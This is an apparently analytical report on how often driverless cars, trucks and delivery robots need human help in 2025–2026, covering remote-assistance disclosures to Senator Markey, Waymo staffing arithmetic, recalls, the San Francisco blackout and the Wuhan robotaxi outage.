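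Version 14 shows how misleading a small sample can be. Its first release appeared to go about 9,300 city miles between critical takeovers, but the figure fell sharply as more owners received the software. Roth found that the peak was based on only a few early drives. To test whether newcomers had caused the drop, he removed owners with less than 50 miles. This changed the share of drives without a critical takeover by no more than half a percentage point for any version, so he rejected that explanation.

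He also compared the same owners across versions, a better test because it keeps some of their habits and local roads constant. Only 17 owners had usable figures for both version 13 and version 14. Their share of drives without a critical takeover rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 did at least as well on version 14. This is weak evidence of improvement, and it may understate the gain because the comparison included only owners who had at least one critical takeover on both versions.

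Roth puts more weight on another result: 76% of owners' records for version 14 contain no critical takeover. He takes this as a sign of very reliable software, but many owners may not have driven far enough to have one. At the tracker's rate of one takeover every 1,950 miles, an owner who logs 535 miles has about a 76% chance of seeing none.

Roth's forecast has a similar weakness. He estimates that Tesla's distance between critical takeovers doubles about once a year, and that around 2031 it will reach the level at which Waymo removed its safety drivers. He sets that level at about 30,000 city miles, which seems to be Waymo's California peak from 2020. That peak was calculated from 21 takeovers, and Waymo's average fell to about 8,000 miles the next year as the company expanded in San Francisco. Using 8,000 instead would move Roth's date about two years earlier, to early 2029, with the same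 Tesla data.

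## How often driverless vehicles ask for remote help

When a company removes the safety driver from its cars, there are no more takeovers to count. People in an operations centre still help the cars, but the company decides whether to disclose how often.

Developers describe their remote staff as advisers. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares those at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, with the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) objects to a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's remote staff answer one car's question and then wait for the next.

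### One request from start to finish

If a lorry is unloading in the lane ahead of a Waymo car, the software may request help even if it could confidently get past alone, because a person's reading of the scene is a useful extra check. Waymo explained what happens after such a request in its February 2026 letter to Senator Markey.

An automatic system passes the request to an available worker whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. The worker watches live video from the car. The video typically takes 150 milliseconds to reach a centre in the United States and 250 to reach one in the Philippines. The worker might choose a lane for the car or suggest a path round the lorry. Waymo has likened this to phoning a friend, according to a document published by the Oregon Legislature.

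The software keeps driving while the worker decides. An answer takes seconds on average, but Waymo says the software usually resolves the question first. If an answer arrives in time, the software compares it with the current scene and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's example videos, a worker suggests a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, then rejoins the traffic when the worker suggests it. The worker then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any car in the fleet. The software's check does not catch every wrong answer, as the school-bus incident in Austin shows.

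Some requests make the car wait for a reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars may do this at a traffic light that has lost power, where they ask a person to confirm that they can cross. Other requests have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether the last rider left the car clean.

The number of interventions therefore depends on where in this process the company counts them. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 requests over 5,000 miles. The software resolves 800 of them before anyone answers. People answer the other 200, and 50 of those answers change what the car does. The company could truthfully report one intervention every 5, 25 or 100 miles.

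### What seven companies told the Senate

On 3 February 2026, Markey asked how many sessions of remote help each company had per mile or per trip, and what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. None of the seven companies gave either number in the letters they sent him in February and March.

| Company | Reply on how often people help | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
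| Aurora | The frequency "varies" | No |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing and is confidential | No |
| Motional | No rate, but some detail on the kinds of request | No |
| Nuro | No figure, partly on security grounds | No |
| Tesla | Skipped the question | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | The rate per mile has fallen "materially"; the figures are confidential | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for clearing a fast road |
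| Zoox | No figure | No |

May Mobility argued that the numbers would mislead because companies have no standard way of counting. The concern is reasonable, since three counts of the same fleet, all made in good faith, can differ widely. But a company could publish its definition with its number, and a rate it measured the same way every year would still be informative.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent remote help would undermine the companies' claims to autonomy even if nobody steers the cars remotely. Frequent help would affect the cost of the service and what happens when many cars need help at once, though it would not change a car's SAE level.

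Only Waymo directly described a trend. It told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced the rate of RA [remote assistance] requests per mile over time" and that it expected this to continue. It gave no dates or percentages, so the size and speed of the decline are unknown.

Waymo also said that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its software performs, even though it offered a fall in that number as a sign of improvement. The two statements can both be right if Waymo means that the number depends on how readily the software asks for help, and that a fall shows progress as long as that readiness stays the same. Waymo did not say whether the software's readiness to ask had changed.

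Waymo could probably determine whether its vehicles are asking for help less often. It keeps records of requests by city and time of day, which it uses to plan staffing, and it could use them to compare the same streets at the same hours from one year to the next. Waymo says that publishing such figures would show competitors how its engineering is progressing.

Motional's reply doesn't show whether its cars now need remote help less often. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions helped a car past an unusual stationary obstacle. That share fell to about 6% after Motional improved the software's lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. Suppose there were 100 sessions over some fixed distance in 2022, 90 for obstacles and ten for other reasons. If there are still ten sessions for other reasons over that distance, the total is now about 10.6, a fall of 89%. But the total could also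 still be 100, if sessions for other reasons have risen from ten to 94.

The first possibility seems more likely, since better lane changes should not create new problems on that scale. Motional also trains its cars on paths its staff have reviewed, so that they need less help in future. But its cars may have moved to places that are harder to drive in since 2022, and some still carry a person.

Koopman (2026) writes in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the industry seems to expect remote assistants to "evaporate any month now", and that it was wrong about this a year earlier and is still wrong. He is right that remote assistants are still needed, but Waymo told Markey only that the rate of requests for help was falling, not that the remote staff would disappear.

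### How much help Waymo's staffing allows

In February 2026, Waymo announced that it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any given time. Its 3,000 cars were driving over 4 million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week. At a hearing earlier that month, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had declined to tell senators how many remote staff the company had, Futurism reports.

These figures set a limit on how much help the cars can receive:

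3,000 cars ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 cars per agent

70 agents × 168 hours in a week = 11,760 agent-hours per week

4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 agent-hours ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour

3,600 seconds ÷ 340 miles ≈ 10.6 agent-seconds per mile

The 70 remote staff cannot secretly be doing all the driving, because each would have to average 340 miles per hour. The cars cover about 10 miles per ride, including miles without passengers, so an average ride can use at most 106 seconds of remote staff time.

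Converting seconds into a number of requests requires knowing how much of their time agents spend on requests and how long each request takes. Waymo does not publish either figure. If agents spend half their time on requests and each request takes 30 seconds, they answer one every 5.7 miles. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Time per request | Miles per answered request, agents always busy | Busy half the time | Busy a tenth of the time |
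|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 5.7 | 28 |
| 2 minutes | 11 | 23 | 113 |

The 10.6 seconds is an upper limit on human time, and the real figure is probably much lower. Requests don't arrive evenly, so Waymo needs spare staff for a busy Friday night or a sudden storm, and some of them will have little to do at other times.

The 70 people also include the Event Response Team, which handles collisions, talks to the police and riders, gathers data for regulators and arranges towing. An hour spent on one collision takes as much of a worker's time as 120 half-minute requests. Checks on whether a car is clean also take time, although they are unrelated to its driving.

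The ceiling applies only to the requests people answer. If the software settles four requests in five before anyone replies, an answer every 5.7 miles would mean a request every 1.1 miles. Waymo says the software settles a "vast majority" of requests, so the cars could be sending many more than the staffing figures suggest.

California's data give a rough lower limit. According to Waymo, the state counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Hubbard's figure of 4.9 stops with remote help per 1,000 miles, or one every 204 miles, apparently follows this definition. If an agent spent two minutes on each stop, these stops would take up 0.6 seconds per mile, or about 6% of the available time. Agents may spend much of the rest waiting or handling short requests that the state doesn't count.

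In 2026, people probably helped Waymo's cars at least once every couple of hundred miles, and perhaps every few miles. This range is approximate because the staffing figure covers the whole fleet in February, while the count of stops covers only California from July to September.

No newer staffing figure appears to be public. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas and keeping the exact size of its fleets private. If 70 agents were still on duty in October, when Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars, each would have had about 57 cars. With 100 agents, each would have had about 40, slightly fewer than in February.

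The workforce is also larger than the number on duty. To keep 70 people on duty around the clock all week, Waymo needs about 294 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness. May Mobility gives its remote staff 80 minutes of breaks in an 8.25-hour working day, so staffing each desk for a single shift takes about 1.2 people.

### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise disclosed more than any of the seven companies Markey wrote to, but only in the crisis after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Weeks after the accident, in November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that the workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, replied on the internet forum Hacker News that the cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. He said the newspaper's mileage figure counted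 requests for help, many of which the car resolved before a person looked at them.

The two sets of figures are consistent. A car that averages 12 miles per hour takes 20 minutes to go four miles. If it gets help 3% of the time and makes one request in those 20 minutes, the request lasts 36 seconds, which is close to the 30 seconds assumed above for Waymo.

Waymo's staffing can be put in the same terms. If its cars average 15 miles per hour, a mile takes 240 seconds, and the 10.6 seconds of agent time per mile is 4.4% of that. If agents are busy half the time, the share is 2.2%. Waymo's cars very likely needed less help in 2026 than Cruise claimed its own did in 2023, given how much Waymo's agents do besides answering cars, but the staffing figures alone don't prove it.

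A taxi that runs around the clock needs 4.2 full-time drivers, because a week has 168 hours and each driver works about 40. Cruise's figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is lower, though many readers took it to mean that a Cruise car needed more people than a taxi with a driver. The figure also covered much more than remote help, which at 3% of driving time would take up only a small fraction of one worker per car.

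Vogt also thought remote help was already so rare that reducing it much further would save little money. If he was right, Cruise's rate might have levelled off because its managers had cheaper ways to save money, even if its engineers could have lowered it further.

### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets its remote staff take direct control, and it described this as a last resort in its letter of 26 March 2026. The staff first try other commands, such as moving the car slightly forward or back, restarting its systems or changing its destination. If these fail, they can take over only once the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and they cannot then drive it faster than 10 miles per hour.

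A delayed picture can do less harm at this low speed. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and about 8 metres at 60. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delay is. Waymo never uses remote driving, and gives sensitivity to delay as its reason. Its closest equivalent lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

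Tesla says that with remote driving, it doesn't have to wait for a first responder or its field staff to move a stuck car. Remote driving could therefore greatly reduce the human time a service needs without reducing the number of interventions. Suppose 100 cars get stuck in a month and each in-person retrieval takes half an hour, for a total of 50 hours. If remote drivers can free 80 of the cars in two minutes each, the total falls to under 13 hours. There are still 100 interventions, but human time has fallen by about three quarters and in-person retrievals by 80%.

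Tesla would therefore look better than Waymo in a comparison of retrievals alone, but worse in one of remote control. Tesla had started its driverless service in Austin only in June 2025, and it told Markey that it would keep building up its remote operations as the service grew.

### Staffing ratios in China

China is the one large market where the government has regulated staffing ratios. According to Human Progress, it required one remote operator for every three vehicles because of worries about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, but regulators have since loosened the rule. Waymo has 43 cars per agent, about 14 times as many as under the original Chinese rule.

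Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, the best-known Chinese robotaxi companies, all built up their services under this rule, which applied however good their software was, so the ratio does not mean that Chinese cars needed 14 times as much help. When a government relaxes such a rule, the ratio can improve immediately without any change in the cars.

The two ratios may not cover the same vehicles either. Waymo divided its whole fleet by the staff on duty, although some of its cars are always charging, being cleaned or parked. The fleet drives 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. At an average of 15 miles per hour, only about 1,600 of the 3,000 cars would be moving at once, or 23 for each agent. The Chinese requirement applies to vehicles on the road, so 23 is the fairer comparison.

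Human Progress presents Waymo's ratio as evidence that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations "without requesting human input". The ratio supports the claim that people contribute little time, but it cannot show how often the cars request input, because a request that the software resolves itself may take no one's time.

### Driverless trucks

Aurora's trucks request advice in unusual situations such as an unexpected road closure. The truck follows a suggestion only if its software can find a safe way to do so, and remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Interiano told Markey that the frequency of requests varies but did not give a range.

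Counting requests per mile would make trucks look better than robotaxis because trucks drive faster. A truck that requests help once an hour at 60 miles per hour does so every 60 miles, while a robotaxi that requests help once an hour at 15 miles per hour does so every 15. Both need the same amount of attention per hour of driving, but the truck's rate per mile is a quarter of the robotaxi's. Freight companies might reasonably prefer the figure per mile, since they charge for distance, but someone planning shifts at an operations centre needs the figure per hour.

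Small driverless fleets need a lot of human time per truck, regardless of how often they request help, because a remote desk has to be staffed day and night. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, three one week and four the next, which averages 42 hours a week, so covering one desk takes four people. If Aurora grew from ten trucks to 100 and still needed only one desk, those four people would cover ten times as many trucks. Human time per truck would fall by 90%, even if each truck needed exactly as much help as before.

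### Sidewalk robots

Woowa Brothers, which runs the food-delivery app Baemin, has used small robots to deliver groceries in Seoul since February 2025. In December 2026, the company announced that the robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention (Lee, 2026). The title of Lee's article, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, mistakenly presents this as a share of journeys. If a robot needed help across a 16-metre crossing on every 2-kilometre trip, it would cover 99.2% of the distance alone but complete no journeys without help.

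Woowa did not say what happened in the remaining 0.8%. The title of Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, gives crosswalks, jams and stuck wheels as the causes, but the company's figures don't break down the causes. The best clue is an August interview with Kim Byung-oh, the head of Woowa's robotics lab, in 전 (2026), in *[인터뷰] "2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다"*. Kim said the robots did about 99% of their driving alone and that his team was still working to reduce the last 1%. He mentioned work on driving in bad weather and a new rear camera to remove a blind spot. His August figure was a round number, so it can't be used to show a 20% improvement between August and December.

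The robots now travel more than 7,000 kilometres a month, and the 0.8% that is still assisted comes to about 56 kilometres, as much as they drove in total each month at launch.

The announcement also reports that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. Orders travelled 17% further in October 2026 than in March 2025, so interventions per kilometre may have fallen slightly more, to about a ninth. The service expanded its radius from 1.5 to 2.5 kilometres over the same period, which makes the improvement more impressive.

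A rough calculation with the reliability-growth formula puts this in perspective. The robots covered 56 kilometres a month at first and have now passed 40,000 in total, according to ETNews' *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (2026). If experience grew from 56 to 40,000 kilometres, or about 714-fold, while interventions fell eightfold, then

β = 1 − ln 8 ÷ ln 714 ≈ 0.68

At that pace, another tenfold cut would take about 1,400 times as much experience, or nearly 60 million kilometres. The estimate rests on only two data points, both of which the company chose. It is probably also too high, because Woowa began its robot project in 2017 and tested on campuses and in apartment complexes before the launch. If the robots started with more than 56 kilometres of experience, the eightfold cut took a smaller multiple of experience than the estimate assumes.

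The staffing ratio improved by about as much as the intervention rate. One operator oversaw two or three robots at launch, more than ten by April 2026 and more than 20 by December. Woowa attributes the gain partly to no longer having operators watch every robot continuously. The system now assigns them a task only when a robot needs help, a change the company could have made without improving the robots.

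The ratio also depends on the size of the fleet. Woowa started with four robots, so an operator could have covered four at most. It now has about 20 in service, and one person covers all or nearly all of them, so the ratio cannot rise much further until Woowa buys more robots.

The service looks less autonomous when measured by human time per kilometre than by the 99.2% figure. If one operator is on duty for the whole 14-hour working day, the service uses about 420 operator-hours a month to cover 7,000 kilometres. That is 3.6 minutes per kilometre, or about 350 seconds per mile. Waymo's remote staff could have spent at most about one thirty-third of that time per mile. Most of the difference probably comes from fleet size and speed. A sidewalk robot travels at about walking pace, and one operator may spend much of the day waiting.

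In the United States, Serve Robotics announced in December 2026 that a new navigation model had cut supervisors' interventions by a third, Rojas reports. The model replaced hand-written rules with a single learned system, and robots also moved more than 50% faster in difficult, crowded places. This fits the argument that more general models can remove many kinds of failure at once. But these results come from an early rollout, and the reduction may change as the model reaches more of Serve's fleet of over 2,000 robots in 150 cities.

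Pedestrians also help these robots. Rojas describes a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot. If pedestrians become more willing to free stuck robots, the company's count of remote interventions will fall.

Woowa's next step will probably make the robots' work harder. In November 2026 it formed a partnership with a property company to explore deliveries inside apartment buildings, where robots would have to use lifts and find individual doors. Customers now collect their orders on the ground floor. If the share of distance the robots travel without help drops after indoor deliveries begin, they may be doing more of the delivery than before.

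### Public trends and staffing ratios

California's count of stops in which driverless cars received remote help is the closest thing to a public data series on such help. Waymo's rate of these stops per mile was flat between the second and third quarters of 2026, but two quarters are too few to show a trend.

The companies mostly report falling rates. Waymo reports a material fall, Woowa an eightfold fall per delivery and Serve a fall of a third. Each company chose what to disclose and when, and a company whose rate had risen would have had little reason to announce it. Still, Woowa's fall is too large to dismiss as selective reporting, and it came while the service was expanding. There is fairly good evidence that rates fall in the first years of a service, but almost no public evidence about what happens after that.

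Staffing ratios are an unreliable substitute for missing data on help requests. Companies disclose them more readily, but a larger fleet needs fewer staff per car even if each car needs just as much help. A common rule of thumb for call centres is that if requests keep R people busy on average, the centre needs about R + √R on duty to keep waits short. The extra √R covers random surges, which partly cancel out when many cars share the same staff.

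If each car needs a remote agent's attention 1% of the time, a fleet of 100 cars keeps one agent busy on average and needs two on duty, or 50 cars per agent. A fleet of 10,000 keeps 100 agents busy and needs 110 on duty, or 91 cars per agent. The number of cars per agent is 82% higher in the larger fleet, even though each car needs help just as often.

Companies can also change the ratio by changing the quality of their service. Zoox told Markey that when its remote staff are too busy, it may make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or pass sessions to another centre. A company could raise its ratio by making riders wait longer for help, while one that wanted faster answers might lower it even as its software improved.

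A staffing ratio is therefore much more useful for estimating the most help a fleet could be getting than for judging whether its need for help is falling. To calculate the rate of answered requests, an outsider would also need to know the fleet's mileage, the share of their time staff spend on requests and the average time a request takes. Waymo already measures its agents' handling time, and Zoox monitors in real time how busy its staff are.

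## What happens when conditions change: new cities, mass outages and wrong advice

Average rates and staffing ratios mostly describe ordinary days. People who expect human help to dwindle and people who expect it to level off disagree most about unusual days, when a fleet enters a new city or something fails across a district. If the software generalises well, problems should stay about as rare as before. If it doesn't, they should become much more common.

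### Expansion in 2026

Waymo reached 14 cities when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and by November it was operating in 15. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars kept encountering unexpected situations they had no script for.

A problem with school buses began in Austin, Texas, before this expansion. Officials there reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The cars usually recognised the bus, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a car that had stopped, or was stopping, could set off again before the bus turned off its red lights or pulled in its stop arm.

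Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 and updated their software, but the school district reported further cases on 12 and 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. The later cases support his conclusion, although in at least one of them a person gave the car wrong advice.

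In April, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept away, The Washington Times (2026) reports. On faster roads, its software could detect a flooded lane and still not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo temporarily suspended service in the city, according to TTNews (2026).

Freeway construction is the clearest test of whether fixes work, because Waymo tried several fixes in one year. The dates below come mainly from The Washington Times (2026), InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) and Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

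| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars enter freeway construction zones near Phoenix six times, and Waymo restricts freeway driving while it adds precautions |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo halts freeway trips |
| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the software to detect and avoid construction zones |
| End of July | Freeway trips resume |
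| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes at least eight more times |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| A few days later | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway trips everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

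These sources describe 13 entries in the five and a half weeks before the May halt and 11 in about six weeks of autumn. Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage, so the rate per mile could have fallen between the two periods. The autumn cases also involved a newer generation of its system, which the June recall did not cover. Even so, the repeated failures are fairly strong evidence that the rate levels off, at least over a year or so, because roadworks are a common hazard and Waymo had already tried to fix the problem.

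The entries outnumber the distinct situations that caused them. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May because they ran the same software, which can spread a flaw or a correction to a whole fleet at once.

Emergency scenes also caused problems. A Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November to correct two faults. The cars could enter closed freeway lanes, and they could fail to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The second fault resembles the school-bus fault of the year before.

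### More problems or a higher rate?

A growing fleet will have more failures even if each car drives as well as before. California's figures suggest that fleet growth explains much of the bad news there. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, while its mileage rose by 18%, according to Hubbard. Collisions per million miles fell by 41%, from about 10.3 to 6.0. Complaints rose, but the rate of stops with remote help stayed flat.

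*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which found that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also disrupt emergency services and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. The collision rate can therefore fall while the cars continue to need help at emergency scenes.

The California figures are a weak test of how expansion affects intervention rates. Waymo's filing covered 18 counties, up from five the quarter before, but Waymo withholds the number of trips in each area. It had said it would enter the new areas gradually, so most of the driving may still have been on familiar streets. A better test would compare the first months in a new city with the same months in an older one, but no public figures seem to allow this.

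### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a junction with a dead signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that they can cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced this check during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and that the check had worked in smaller outages.

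Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that from about noon its cars handled traffic lights that had lost power without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. it began recalling some cars because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed down, and some cars waited at junctions for them. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

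Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or nearly two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both mistakenly describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, there were at most 23 per 100 crossings, and congestion caused some of the stops.

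Waymo's whole California fleet averaged about 1,760 stops with remote help per day in the third quarter of 2026. The power cut caused nearly that many in 11 hours in part of one city. But 1,593 extra stops would raise a quarterly total of that size by only 1%, so an outage like this can barely show up in a quarterly average.

It is unclear how long the cars were stopped. Waymo at first kept even the number of stops confidential, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives declined to say how long the obstructions lasted. City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) show that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41. Waymo cars also obstructed firefighters at two fires, including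 the one at the substation.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

The agency identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Its cars presumably still had to pass dark junctions on the way back. The agency thinks the true number of incidents was higher, since its staff had more urgent work than recording them.

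In about 96% of the long stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders moved two more, but city records list at least four moves by first responders. California's new immobilization reports would leave out more than 1,500 of the stops, because nobody had to retrieve or drive those cars.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there have more context and ask for confirmation less often. At the hearing, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but did not say how many staff it had added.

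The cars could already handle dark signals, so the power cut is not a clear example of the heavy tail. The trouble came from a precaution that Waymo had kept while its fleet grew. Koopman told Fortune that it was an operational management failure, not a failure of the cars' software. The episode therefore supports the view that companies keep people involved on purpose. If the blackout setting works, the episode will also support the view that help keeps shrinking, because one change will have removed a large source of requests. Whether it works will remain uncertain until the fleet meets another outage of similar size.

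### Why surges determine staffing

Suppose 1,000 cars ask for help within one minute. The company has 70 agents, the number Waymo had on duty worldwide in February 2026, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The time needed to clear the requests is

1,000 requests × 30 seconds ÷ 70 agents ≈ 429 seconds

or about seven minutes. If the requests all arrive together, only 280 cars get an answer within two minutes. The company would need 250 agents to answer everyone in two minutes, and 500 to do it in one.

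On an ordinary day, requests might keep 35 agents busy on average. The call-centre rule of thumb is then to have 35 + √35, or about 41, on duty. The rule assumes that cars need help independently of one another, but a power cut makes hundreds of them need help at once. To be ready for such a surge, a company would have to pay 250 agents, more than 200 of whom would usually have nothing to do. Cutting ordinary requests tenfold would not reduce that number as long as the same surge remained possible.

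Fleet growth makes this worse. Random requests for help even out across a large fleet, but if a power cut makes every car in a district request help, five times as many cars there will send five times as many requests.

The queue can also keep refilling, because a car that gets an answer may need another at the next dark signal. Suppose 800 cars each need confirmation after every two minutes of driving. The 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 800 ÷ 140 ≈ 5.7 minutes. In that time it drives for two minutes, gets help for half a minute and waits for more than three, so traffic moves very slowly even though nearly every car eventually moves on by itself.

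If the software requests help at only one in four dark traffic signals, each car sends a request once every eight minutes of driving, and the fleet sends about 94 a minute. The agents can easily handle that many, so the queue disappears. The company could also end the queue by parking more than half of the cars. Either measure would be much cheaper than keeping 200 spare agents on duty.

Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the San Francisco hearing that the company can increase its supply of remote help to match demand. That should work well when a storm is forecast. It would be harder in an event like the substation fire, when Waymo suspended service less than an hour after requests surged. Extra staff would have had to start work within that time.

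A surge can therefore keep human time per mile high even while the average rate of requests falls. However, software that requests help less often will also reduce the surge. The number of people a company needs on standby depends on how many of its cars a single event could leave waiting for a response.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to GDN Online. Some passengers could open the doors but were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Wang (2026) mentions videos showing that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

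Passengers had trouble getting help. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a man who was stuck for nearly two hours on a ring road as trucks sped past. The car's emergency calls kept cutting off. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) reports that another passenger needed more than a dozen attempts over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car. After an hour he asked the police for help, and they found a driver to move the car somewhere he could get out.

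In San Francisco, the power cut changed the conditions on the road. In Wuhan, the failure seems to have come from the company's own system, although police were still investigating the cause when they announced the failure. More driving experience would not necessarily prevent such a failure, because it can happen in ordinary road conditions.

A generous staffing ratio might not have helped much either. China's original rule of one remote worker for every three cars would have required at least 33 workers for 100 cars. But remote workers cannot move the cars if the fault cuts the link between the cars and the operations centre. People then have to go to each car, as the police arranged in at least one case.

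The Wuhan outage therefore supports the view that a small need for human help will last, though for a different reason from the heavy tail. As long as a fleet depends on shared systems that can fail, somebody has to be able to recover the cars. The outage also supports the view that the work moves elsewhere, since Baidu's staffing figures would probably not include the time police spent. A rate averaged over a year would show little of this, because the need may arise on only one evening.

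### Wrong advice about a school bus

Staffing calculations usually assume that the people who answer are right. On 12 January 2026, a remote worker was wrong about a school bus in Austin, according to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus stopped to pick up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past with the stop arms still out. A driver behind it followed, and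 nobody crashed.

The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suggested that the agent may have lacked a US driving licence or seen a delayed picture. Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines cannot be the reason, because this agent was in Michigan. The office also noted that every company it questioned had promised that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. This car stopped correctly, but then acted on the agent's answer and drove past the bus.

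The case also complicates Koopman's criticism of the December recall. Waymo had updated the software a month earlier to keep cars from leaving too soon, and this car did stop and wait. The new software may have worked until a person overruled it. The same may not be true of the other cases after the recall, which the NTSB was still investigating.

Asking for help is useful only if the person is wrong less often than the car would be alone. Suppose cars ask about 1,000 school buses whose signals are on, and would wrongly drive past five of them without help. If the agents wrongly answer "No" for ten, asking doubles the number of illegal passes. Waiting until the stop arms went in would usually delay a car only briefly, so a company could avoid both kinds of mistake by making the car stay put whatever the agent answered.

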